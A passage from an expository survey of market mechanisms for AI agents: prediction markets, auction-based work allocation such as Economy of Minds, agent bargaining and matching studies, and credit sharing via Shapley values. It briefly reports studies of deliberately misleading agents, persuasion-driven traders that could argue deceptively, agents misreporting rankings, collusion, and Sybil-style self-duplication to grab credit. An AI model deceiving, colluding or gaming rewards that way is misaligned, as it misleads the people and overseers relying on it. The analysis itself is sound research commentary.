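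Thin trading is another danger, because the price in a market with one informed trader is just that trader's opinion. Hanson's software lets a lone trader act, but the sponsor still has to choose b. At b = 10, a mistaken agent can move the price from 0.5 to 0.8 for only 9.2. At b = 1,000, an agent that spends 100 on yes moves the price only to about 0.55, however good its evidence. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that under any pricing formula, a sponsor who wants a minimum level of liquidity must accept a minimum worst-case loss. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, which found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

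A manipulator who pushes the price the wrong way loses money to anyone who corrects it. Hanson has argued that manipulation can even improve accuracy, because it increases what informed traders can earn. But this only works if informed traders notice the false price and can afford to correct it. Galanis cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, who randomly shocked prices in 817 markets and found that the effect was still present 60 days later.

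Begin and colleagues compared a market with a debate when some agents had instructions to mislead. With nine honest agents and one malicious one, the debate gave the right answer 74 per cent of the time and the market 68 per cent. With one honest agent and nine malicious ones, the debate fell to 44 per cent, worse than guessing, and the market to 60 per cent. Agents carried their winnings and losses across 50 questions, so those that bet against the truth tended to have less to bet later. A manipulator with outside funds, or one that profits elsewhere from a false price, would not run out of money this way.

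All these payments depend on somebody eventually learning the answer. A sponsor can find out today whether a program passes its tests, but may wait years to learn whether a drug works and may never learn whether a line of research was promising. The sponsor could ask a judge to settle the question, but traders would then be forecasting the judge's decision. If the judge shares a common misconception, an agent that knows better loses money by betting on the truth.

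### Market making without money

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, propose a "market-making framework" that needs no outcome at all. It has two agents, both copies of the same model:

1. The market maker reads a question and gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability.
2. The trader reads this and writes a one-sentence argument for or against it. Its instructions are to shift the probability as far as it can, without making anything up.
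3. The market maker reads the trader's arguments so far and gives a new judgment.
4. The exchange continues until the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another, or until the market maker has given ten judgments.

The framework has no shares, budgets or payments, and the trader's only goal is to change the market maker's mind. The trader therefore aims to persuade rather than to be right, although Gho and colleagues argue that trading rewards truthful contributions. In Hanson's market, a trader who moves the price of yes from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 47.0 if the answer is yes and loses 91.6 if it is no. In Gho and colleagues' framework, the same move is equally successful in both cases.

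The stopping rule depends on whether the market maker's opinion has settled. A market maker that gives the same wrong answer three times and ignores good objections stops just as early as one that gives the right answer three times. One that gives 0.42, 0.50 and then 0.58 also stops, although it has just moved from one side of 0.5 to the other.

The method could still favour the truth if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones, since an opinion that survives every available objection would then probably be right. Debate before a judge depends on a similar advantage, but here the trader may argue for whichever side will move the number most, and no rival answers it. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that this goal could lead traders to argue deceptively, and they did not test the method with deceptive agents.

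They tried it with 16 models on five sets of yes/no questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared each model's final answer with its first. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. Alibaba's Qwen3 models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the set, with one gain of 20 points. On factual questions, OpenAI's models gained about 3 points and Meta's Llama models gained 5. On three other sets, OpenAI's models gained 1 to 2 points and Llama models about 1. Both groups lost about 1 point on questions about justice.

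The baseline is one answer from one agent, while the full method may use ten judgments as well as the trader's arguments. Gho and colleagues report no majority vote using the same amount of computation, so the gains may come from the extra computation. But when Begin and colleagues had a single agent revise its own answers for three rounds, its accuracy on factual questions fell by 9 points. Gho and colleagues also claim an advantage of up to 8 per cent over debate, but give no table of results. Several of these researchers later worked on the study by Begin and colleagues, in which agents traded shares under Hanson's rule and did no better than a single agent.

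### Selling information without giving it away

A trader in a prediction market can profit from evidence without showing it to anyone, but the sponsor receives only a price. An agent that wants to build on another's work needs the evidence, which is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A seller who shows nothing has to rely on a title or a reputation, which makes it easier for careless reports to displace careful ones.

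Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tried to solve this problem with buyer agents that forget what they don't buy. In their simulated market, a person gives a buyer agent a question and a budget, and the agent posts a request on a bulletin board. Agents acting for document owners search the owners' collections and reply with whole passages and prices. The buyer's software ranks up to 50 of these passages and sends the top three to a language model, which reads them and decides which to buy. The market then deletes the rejected passages from the buyer agent's memory. The agent can use what it has bought to ask further questions, and its final answer draws only on passages it has bought.

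The market sold passages from 725 research papers about language models. Rahaman and colleagues used 110 questions, each written so that a particular passage would answer it. Agents gave better answers when they could inspect passages before buying and when they had larger budgets. The researchers also tested whether models would waste money by buying two rewordings of the same passage, or the more expensive of the two. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, were prone to such irrational choices. They often chose better when told to imagine an argument between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money.

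These models are now several generations old, and the market was simpler than a real one. Sellers could not change their prices, which depended on how often other papers had cited the first author. A real seller could charge more for a passage that many buyers wanted, or undercut a rival selling the same facts.

The forgetting also depends on who controls the agent's memory. The market's software controlled it in the experiment, but a buyer that runs its agent on its own computers could keep a copy of everything the agent reads. The seller therefore has to trust whoever runs the market, and nothing in the design stops a buyer from passing on information it has bought. Inspection also helps an agent judge relevance more than truth. An agent can tell whether a passage answers its question by reading it, but it may have to repeat the experiment the passage reports to find out whether the answer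 is right.

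## Can markets allocate work and resources among AI agents?

A market that allocates work must pay agents for what they know, as a prediction market does, and also for useful steps they take long before anyone knows whether the task will succeed.

### From agoric computing to the Hayek machine

In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs pay for one another's services and bid for processor time and storage. A program that earned too little to pay for its storage would lose it. They called this approach agoric, after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city.

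In 1985, John Holland described the bucket brigade, a method for rewarding early steps. Simple if-then rules bid for the right to act, and the winner paid its bid to the rules that had set up its turn, so payments passed back from rule to rule. In the 1990s, Eric Baum built the Hayek machine, in which agents bought the right to act on a task and then sold it to the next agent. Agents that paid more than they earned went bankrupt.

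### How Economy of Minds works

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Baum's machine with language models. All the agents in a population run on the same model, but each has its own instructions, a bid and some virtual money. The instructions set out when the agent should act and what it should do. A task then proceeds through a series of auctions:

1. Every agent reads the current state of the task and decides whether its condition for acting holds. If it does, the agent is eligible.
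2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the house, because nobody acted before it.
4. The winner acts, which changes the state of the task, and the next auction begins.
5. When the task ends, the last agent to act collects the reward.

Suppose a planner wins the first auction with a bid of 2, a solver wins the next with 5, and a checker wins the last with 8 and earns a reward of 10.

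| | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 from the solver | 3 |
| Solver | 5 | 8 from the checker | 3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 as the reward | 2 |
| House | 0 | 2 from the planner | 2 |

The gains add up to the reward. The planner receives none of the reward directly, but it profits because it left the task in a state the solver would pay 5 for.

If the task fails, the planner and the solver still gain 3 each, while the checker loses 8. The losses reach the earlier agents only gradually. With a bid of 8, the checker breaks even if it collects the reward 80 per cent of the time. If it succeeds less often, it eventually goes bankrupt and the software removes it. If the next-highest bid at that step is 4, the solver then pays 5 for a position it can sell for only 4, so it starts to lose money too. Until then, the planner's and the solver's gains may come from the money that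 the checker received when it joined. To limit this problem, Qi and colleagues have the software restore the survivors' wealth to what it was before the task and run the task again whenever an agent goes bankrupt during it.

Agents also pay rent at intervals, which eventually removes those that rarely win an auction. To replace lost agents, the system writes new instructions, either by varying those of the richest agent (exploitation) or by correcting those of an agent that failed (exploration).

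A newcomer receives its bid the first time it is eligible:

new bid = highest bid among the other eligible agents + a small random amount.

It therefore wins its first auction, which lets the system test it. Its bid never changes afterwards. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland did, but keeping each agent's initial bid fixed worked best. They note Baum's finding that adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles.

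No agent changes its bid, but bids across the population can still rise towards the value of the work. Suppose the solver's work is worth 8 to the next agent. A copy of the solver that enters with a bid of 5.1 wins the work and gains 2.9 each time. Later copies enter at 5.2, 5.3 and so on, until a copy bids more than 8 and loses money. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the value of the best agent's work if the same situations keep recurring and good new agents keep arriving.

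Before that point, the highest bidder may not be the best agent. A newcomer whose work is worth only 6 can enter with a bid of 5.1, make a profit and take all the work from the original solver, which must still pay rent but earns nothing. This matters because most of the populations trained on only 30 to 100 tasks. The market is also vulnerable to collusion, because payments within a colluding group cancel out and the group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money in its dealings with everyone else.

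### How well Economy of Minds performed

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. In mathematics, it solved competition problems using planners, executors and verifiers that could each write only short passages. In financial research, agents that could each use only one of four tools answered questions about company filings. The scientific tasks were open-ended research questions. In chip design, agents looked for ways to run 24 calculations with the lowest product of energy and time. On the last task, Cloudcast, agents rewrote a program to reduce the cost of moving data between computing centres.

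Qi and colleagues compared the market with different systems depending on the task. These included a single agent with access to every tool, a debate between agents, and GEA, a system in which complete agents improve by sharing experience. They also included DOSA, a specialised method for chip design, and OpenEvolve, which improves a program through repeated revisions.

| Task | Economy of Minds, mean | Economy of Minds, best | Comparisons |
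|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | Single agent 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | Single agent 45%, debate 50%, GEA 50% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | not reported | Single agent 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Data transfer (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve 930 |

The choice between mean and best scores matters most in mathematics. Qi and colleagues state in the abstract that a population of weak agents outperforms a stronger single agent, but this claim rests on the best run, which scored 57.0 per cent. On average, the population scored eight percentage points lower than the single agent. For scientific research, they calculated the mean and best scores across versions of the population saved during training. That best score is the highest of several results on the same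 test questions, so it probably overstates the system's performance.

The finance and science test sets had only 20 tasks each, so the best science score of 20 per cent means four tasks, compared with one for GEA. In finance, the population scored 60 per cent at the end of its main run, the equivalent of two tasks more than debate and GEA. The chip design and data transfer results are stronger, because even the averages beat the alternatives.

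The systems did not use equal amounts of computation. On the data transfer task, Economy of Minds ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but an episode can involve many agents and actions, so we can't tell from these counts which system used more. Every agent also has to check at each step whether it is eligible. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the populations had between 10 and 17 agents, and that the researchers still plan to compare groups with single models that have equal computing budgets. Qi and colleagues also did not report results for a majority vote, which groups of agents have found hard to beat.

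In financial research, removing exploration from the market cut the mean score from 52.5 to 26.0 per cent, and removing exploitation cut it to 33.5 per cent. Removing auctions cut it only to 48.0 per cent, still above the single agent's score. So most of the measured benefit came from keeping, varying and correcting agents' instructions, not from using bids to decide who acts. In scientific research, nine of the eleven successful training episodes relied on descendants of one agent. Its instructions grew from four general points to eight specific checks, such as putting a result back into the original equations.

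The market also supported specialists. When Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent with access to all four financial tools, its descendants multiplied briefly, but only one generalist was left by the end of training, while some types of specialist had grown to between five and eight agents.

### Buying and reselling a task

The agents in Economy of Minds don't decide how much to bid. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object that such agents are not really economic actors because they don't try to increase their own profit. In their system, an agent buys a task in its current state, works on it and sells it to the next agent. A small neural network attached to each agent learns how much to bid, while the language model that does the work stays the same.

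The agent first estimates what the task is worth to it:

value = expected resale price − cost of doing the work.

It then bids a fraction of that value. If the task is worth 8 and the agent bids 90 per cent, it pays 7.2 and expects to keep 0.8. With the most successful learning method, the agent lowers the fraction after it wins an auction and raises it after it loses one.

This gives a lone buyer too much power. If the checker in the earlier example is the only agent able to finish the task, it can bid almost nothing instead of 8. The solver then loses nearly all of the 5 it paid and stops buying from the planner, so the chain breaks down even though the finished task is worth 10.

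Gemp and colleagues studied a simulated translation market in which the cheapest way to translate from French to English was through Spanish, at a cost of 2 cents instead of 50. With only one agent for each pair of languages, the market collapsed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the cheap route, although two of the four learning methods still did poorly with two agents per pair and needed four agents.

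A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, gives agents a reason to bid what the task is worth to them. But if the previous agent receives only the runner-up's bid, it may earn too little to cover its costs. Michael Chang and colleagues showed in 2020 that identical copies of every agent would solve this, because the two highest bids would be equal. The winner would then make no profit, though, so agents with different owners would have little reason to take part. The market can instead pay the previous agent the winner's full bid, but somebody has to cover the difference between the two bids. In the translation market with lone buyers, this subsidy reached 88 cents at one step of a task worth a dollar. Gemp and colleagues therefore mostly used first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid.

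They also used auctions to decide how much effort to spend on hard mathematics problems. Some agents bid to propose an answer, others to check or refine it, and a submitter bid to hand it in. Work stopped when the submitter valued the current answer more than any other agent valued taking another step.

| Method | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always refine once | 70.5% | 1 |
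| Always refine twice | 71.8% | 2 |
| Router that a prompt tells when to refine | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The auction's lead of about two percentage points over the router was statistically significant, but it may not be due to the market. Gemp and colleagues trained the networks that valued each step, while the router relied on a prompt. A central router trained on the same data might have done as well. The table also counts only refinements, so it omits the computation used to value each step.

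That cost can be large. In another test, agents had to find information held by different publishers. A market using a small model answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, while a single agent using the same model answered 48 per cent. A single agent with a larger model answered 79 per cent but cost ten times as much as the market. Nearly half the market's cost came from a central assessor, a language model that rated how relevant each agent was to the task. On a test that required combining facts from several passages, the market and a single agent both scored 85 per cent, but the market cost about eight times as much, including the assessor.

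Results also depended on how agents learned to bid. With a standard reinforcement learning method instead of the one described above, the publisher market answered 40 per cent of questions, fewer than the single agent. None of these markets can divide a task among agents that work at the same time, because each agent must wait for the previous one to finish.

### Can agents estimate what their work is worth?

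Gemp and colleagues trained separate networks partly because language models are poor at assessing their own abilities. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested this by asking six models to predict whether they would complete each of 93 software repair tasks and how many tokens they would use. Google's Gemini 3 Pro predicted that it would succeed 93 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted 63 per cent, but both succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Only two models, both from Anthropic, predicted success more accurately than a forecast that used the model's average success rate for every task. The median estimate of token use was about 2 per cent of the actual amount.

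These mistakes affect who gets the work. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the lowest price at which each model would expect to break even:

price = [cost + 2 × (1 − p)]/p,

where p is the model's estimated chance of success and 2 is a penalty in dollars for failure. If the work costs 10 cents and the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it should ask for about 63 cents. If it thinks its chance is 63 per cent, it asks for $1.33. If it thinks its chance is 93 per cent, it asks for only 26 cents.

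In simulated auctions, each model won a task if its price was below a randomly drawn limit of up to one dollar. GPT-5.2 was underconfident. It won 5 per cent of auctions and earned less than a cent per task, but would have earned 39 cents if it had known which tasks it could solve. Gemini was overconfident, but it won 85 per cent of auctions and earned 30 cents per task, the most of any model. So the auctions rewarded confidence more than self-knowledge. Telling models about their record on other tasks improved their predictions but not their average profit.

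Some of the apparent underconfidence may arise because models had to predict their success in one attempt but could test and revise their code in the actual runs. Better allocation could still be valuable. On 50 of the tasks, the best single model, GPT-5.2, solved 37, while choosing the right model for each task would have solved 42.

### How well do language models trade?

Even agents that know exactly what a good is worth to them may not trade efficiently. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) replaced people with language models in a market experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. The market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices until a buyer and a seller agree on a price.

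The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, and both sets of limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The equilibrium price was $2.00, at which six buyers would buy and six sellers would sell. In each of five rounds, the software gave randomly chosen agents up to 300 turns to improve the best price on their side or accept the best price on the other.

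The table gives results for the fifth round. Price dispersion measures how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of that price.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |

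Price dispersion among people fell from 11.8 per cent in the first round to 3.5 per cent in the fifth. Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar trend, starting at 27.6 per cent. None of the models got as close to the equilibrium price as people did in any round. The model results are averages over ten runs, whereas the human results come from a single market.

The models mostly lost gains by holding out for a slightly better price. The vast majority of improved offers changed the price by only one cent, and GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between bids and asks had almost closed before accepting. If the gap starts at a dollar and closes by a cent per turn, each trade takes about 100 turns, so 300 turns allow only three trades. GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. More turns might have allowed more trades, but Struski and colleagues point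 out that slow trading is a disadvantage in its own right. For agents that divide up work, slow trading would also take tokens they could have used for the work.

A double auction doesn't require clever traders, which makes it less surprising that the smallest model did best. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that simulated traders that named random prices, but never traded at a loss, captured almost all the possible gains. Clever bargaining can reduce the total gains if it makes agents miss profitable trades. Struski and colleagues tested too few models to establish whether larger ones generally trade worse.

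### When information helps one trader and hurts the group

An agent that bargains for someone needs to know what that person would accept, but the other side could use the same information against them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents bargained for about seventy people at Anthropic and made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. If a buyer hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000, the buyer's agent needs to know both figures. A seller who learned the higher figure could demand nearly all of it.

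Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models with three levels of information. Agents knew only their own values, also knew the ranking of the other side's values, or also knew the other side's exact values. When agents traded two kinds of goods, giving them exact values instead of rankings lowered the total gains of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72 to 86 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 had more room to improve because it had missed many good trades when it knew only the rankings.

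More information can help agents find valuable trades, but it can also help one side take more of the value. Suppose agent A has apples, which it values at 1 each, and wants bread, which it values at 4 a loaf. Agent B has bread, which it values at 2 a loaf, and wants apples, which it values at 5 each. If they trade two apples for two loaves, each gains 6, for a total of 12. If they trade one apple for two loaves, A gains 7 and B gains 1, for a total of 8. If A knows only that B prefers apples to bread, it can't be sure that B would accept the second trade. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain, so it can offer that trade and gain 1 more while B gains 5 less.

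Something similar happened with GPT-6 Sol in markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make counteroffers that benefited the proposer but reduced the total gain. Exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and reduced the other agent's by 22.5. The average number of these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. Such offers do not always lead to worse results. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them when it had exact values, yet its total gains rose from 69 to 79 per cent.

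In one-shot double auctions, too much information can prevent a trade. Suppose a good is worth 100 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid only 60 and the seller may ask for 80, so no trade takes place and they lose a possible joint gain of 60. This helps explain why, when agents learned exact values, the gains they realised fell from 95 to 64 per cent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97 to 62 per cent for Grok 4.7. Ranking their bids and asks would still have matched almost exactly the right buyers and sellers, but too many bids were below the asks. All six pairings of different models also did worse with exact values, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

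Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both sets of auctions. In the one-shot auctions, it captured 97 per cent of possible gains when agents knew the order of one another's values, and 78 per cent when they knew the exact values. In Struski and colleagues' longer auctions, where agents knew only their own limits, it captured between 58 and 83 per cent. The auctions also differed in size, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from information or the number of turns. But a model that trades efficiently under one set of rules may not do so under another.

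Giving agents exact values helps more when good trades are harder to find. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, it improved the total gains of nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 64 to 80 per cent. Results came close to the maximum when a mediator used the exact values to propose a trade that maximised total gains, and both agents were free to refuse it. However, this works only if the mediator has the agents' true values, which the researchers supplied in these experiments.

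### Matching agents without prices

Some allocation problems don't require prices. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) asked agents to pair five job seekers with five companies, and also tested school and nursery admissions. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds or submitted rankings to software that made the match.

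One of the methods was deferred acceptance. Each job seeker applies to its first choice, and each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. Rejected job seekers apply to their next choice, and a company can drop its current applicant if one it prefers applies. The matches become final when nobody has another application to make. If everyone reports their rankings honestly, the result is stable, meaning no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they have.

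Deferred acceptance produced a stable result at least 86 per cent of the time in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly chosen partners, the result was stable at most 60 per cent of the time. Negotiation usually worked better when job seekers could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings the result was stable almost every time.

The methods also differed in how often their results were efficient, meaning that no job seeker could do better without making another worse off. Letting job seekers choose in random order was efficient at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with at most 46 per cent for negotiation with random partners. Another method, which finds chains of job seekers who would benefit from exchanging their priorities, was efficient less than half the time in some settings. It should always be efficient if agents report their rankings honestly, so some agents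 must have misreported them in the inefficient cases, although an agent can never gain by doing so.

Hoshino and colleagues nonetheless found that agents ranked their choices truthfully under deferred acceptance substantially more often than people did in a comparable experiment. Between 45 and 55 per cent of the human participants ranked truthfully. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it might have negotiated better or misreported more skilfully with more computation.

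The researchers told each agent what it preferred. Agents that rank tasks for themselves would first have to judge which tasks they do well, and most of the models in Fradkin and Krishnan's study were poor at judging this.

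## How should credit be shared among agents that build on each other's work?

In Economy of Minds, each agent earns credit by receiving the bid that the next agent pays. When agents read one another's results for free, as in Station, a designer who wants to reward them individually needs another way to divide the credit. Human researchers use credit to get jobs, promotions and grants, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). An AI agent has no career, so credit affects what it does only if it brings something else, such as a higher reward in training, more computing time or money for its owner.

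### How credit steers effort

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether scientists who all follow the evidence might do worse as a group than scientists who want to win a prize. If the evidence slightly favours one theory and everybody works on that theory, nobody develops the alternative, which may turn out to be right. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysics seemed to rule out continental drift, and Kitcher thought it was better for geology that a few people kept working on it anyway.

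An invented example shows how his argument works. Five agents must each choose between two rival hypotheses, which can't both be true. One has a 0.6 chance of being true and the other 0.3. If a hypothesis is true, each agent working on it has an independent 50 per cent chance of establishing it, so the probability that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The first agent to establish the true hypothesis wins a prize, and all the agents working on it are equally likely to be first.

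| Agents on the likelier and the other hypothesis | Group succeeds | Chance of the prize for each agent on the likelier | Chance for each agent on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 58% | 11.6% | – |
| 4 and 1 | 71% | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| 3 and 2 | 75% | 17.5% | 11.3% |

Agents that care only about backing the hypothesis most likely to be true all choose the first hypothesis, and the group succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If the agents want the prize instead, one of them gains by switching to the other hypothesis, which raises its chance of winning from 11.6 to 15.0 per cent. A second agent that switched would lower its own chance from 14.1 to 11.3 per cent, so four agents stay with the first hypothesis and one works on the other. The group then succeeds 71 per cent of the time.

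The prize-seekers still fall short of the best split, 3 and 2. The fourth agent on the likelier hypothesis adds less than 4 percentage points to the group's chance of success but has a 14 per cent chance of the prize, most of which it takes from the other three. This shortfall shrinks in larger groups. Kitcher shows that if hypotheses respond quickly to extra work, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the hypotheses' chances. Thirty agents would settle at 20 and 10 and succeed almost 90 per cent of the time, the most any split could achieve.

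Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating resources among research programmes. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, describe a scheme Strevens calls Marge, which pays scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. Under Marge, the fourth agent in the example would expect 3.75 per cent of the prize for staying and 7.5 per cent for switching, so the group would split 3 and 2 between the projects.

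Marge requires somebody to know every agent's marginal contribution. The priority rule, science's custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first, requires only a record of who was first. If all the agents are equally fast, the rule gives them the chances in the table. Strevens argues that the rule suits science because a second success usually benefits society little.

These models assume that scientists know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg relaxed this assumption in simulations of 500 scientists who chose between two projects that differed only in difficulty. They spread the scientists over a map 35 units wide, rewarded them under the Marge scheme and limited how far each could see. When scientists could see colleagues no more than 12 units away, a majority chose the easier project, which was a severe misallocation for a community of that size. When they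 could see less than 7 units, nobody chose the harder project.

Software can solve this problem for agents by publishing a list of who is working on what. But agents also need to know each project's chances of success. Muldoon and Weisberg found that scientists who lacked this knowledge divided themselves poorly among projects.

Kitcher also argues that large communities can neglect a hypothesis that needs several workers before it makes any progress, because nobody gains by being the first to switch to it. He suggests that laboratory directors can help by moving several people at once. The owner of several agents could do the same.

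### What a race for credit costs

Ryan Hill, an economist who studies scientific races, says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* that competition can encourage effort and timely disclosure. It can also make researchers publish too soon. For example, an agent might have a result that is 70 per cent likely to be right. Another day of checking would raise this to 90 per cent, but a rival has a 30 per cent chance of publishing first. If only the first correct result earns credit, the agent's expected credit is 0.70 if it publishes now and 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9) if it checks, so it publishes now.

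A designer can change this choice by letting a runner-up keep 80 per cent of the credit, which makes checking worth 0.85. The designer can also penalise wrong claims. If an agent loses more than about 0.3 for a wrong claim, checking is worthwhile even when the runner-up gets nothing.

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, seem to face the same choice. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that the most promising structures attracted more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that competition caused much of the haste. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

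Stein (2021) reports in her doctoral thesis that teams beaten to a result in these races were only 2.5 per cent less likely to publish, though they were 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal and received 20 per cent fewer citations. Scientists hurried even though losers still received some credit, so giving more credit to runners-up may reduce haste without ending it. It would also make popular races more attractive, and the prize in the example above already draws one agent too many to the more likely hypothesis.

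Secrecy is a greater danger for agents that build on each other's work. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that structural biologists preferred to delay releasing their data for as long as possible to keep a competitive advantage. An agent in a race likewise has a reason to hide a partial result that a rival could finish, and agents that stop sharing what they know lose the main advantage of working together.

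The priority rule also gives nobody a reason to check a result that someone else has published. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Strevens's defence of the rule relies on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate. A second success adds little only if the first result was correct. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, raise a different objection: if two people make the same discovery at about the same time, the better-known one may get the credit because news of their discovery reaches more people. A shared library that records when each agent posted its result avoids that problem but makes it easier to claim credit by posting early.

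### Sharing the credit for a joint result

A race has one winner, whereas a joint report may draw on work by every agent in the group. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint reward by giving each member its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. If v(S) is the value of what a set of members S achieves without the others, member i of a group of n receives

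φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For example, suppose A and B report the same finding and C reports a different one, and each finding is worth 1. C adds 1 whenever it joins. A adds 1 if it joins before B, which happens in half of the orders, and nothing otherwise. The same is true of B, so A and B receive 0.5 each, and C receives 1.

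The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a reward that pays out exactly the whole reward, pays members equally if they contribute equally, pays nothing to a member that never adds anything, and gives each member the same total whether the sponsor scores two tasks together or separately. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes using it to divide computing budgets among agents, to set payments when agents have different owners, and to find agents that benefit from others' work without contributing. The proposal first deducts each agent's running cost, so an agent that costs more to run must add more to earn the same credit.

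Calculating the value can be difficult. Twenty agents can form more than a million different sets, so software has to estimate the average from a random sample of orders. The calculation also depends on what each set would have achieved. This is easy to work out when the result is a list of separate findings, but much harder when C would have tried something else if it hadn't read A's paper.

### Cheap copies

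An agent is much easier to duplicate than a person, because its owner can run a second copy in moments. Suppose A and B report the same finding and get half the credit each. If B's owner adds a copy that reports it too, each of the three gets a third. B's owner now has two thirds of the credit and A has one third, although the group has learned nothing new. With nine identities, B's owner would get 90 per cent. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when contributions overlap like this, an agent never loses credit by replicating itself.

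An agent can also gain credit by splitting its contribution across accounts when contributions are complementary. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which a result is worth 1 but needs the data of both A and B, so each receives half. If A divides its data between two accounts and the result needs all the pieces, each of the three accounts receives a third, so A gets two thirds. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody gains by opening more accounts.

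*On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) defines a payment rule as false-name-proof, or Sybil-proof, if nobody has an incentive to use more than one identity. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023) shows that such a rule must lack at least one of the Shapley value's other properties. If the payment for a finding depends only on how many accounts report it, the payment per account must at least halve with each extra account. Otherwise, someone could gain by reporting it from two accounts. Ten honest reporters would then share at most 2 per cent of what a lone reporter would earn.

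Under the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every set of other members, an agent that duplicates a finding gains no credit by adding a copy of itself. Suppose A and B report the same finding and each receive half the credit. If B adds a copy, each of the three accounts receives a quarter, so B's total stays at half. But A's share falls to a quarter, so B can still hurt a rival by copying itself, and the remaining quarter goes to nobody.

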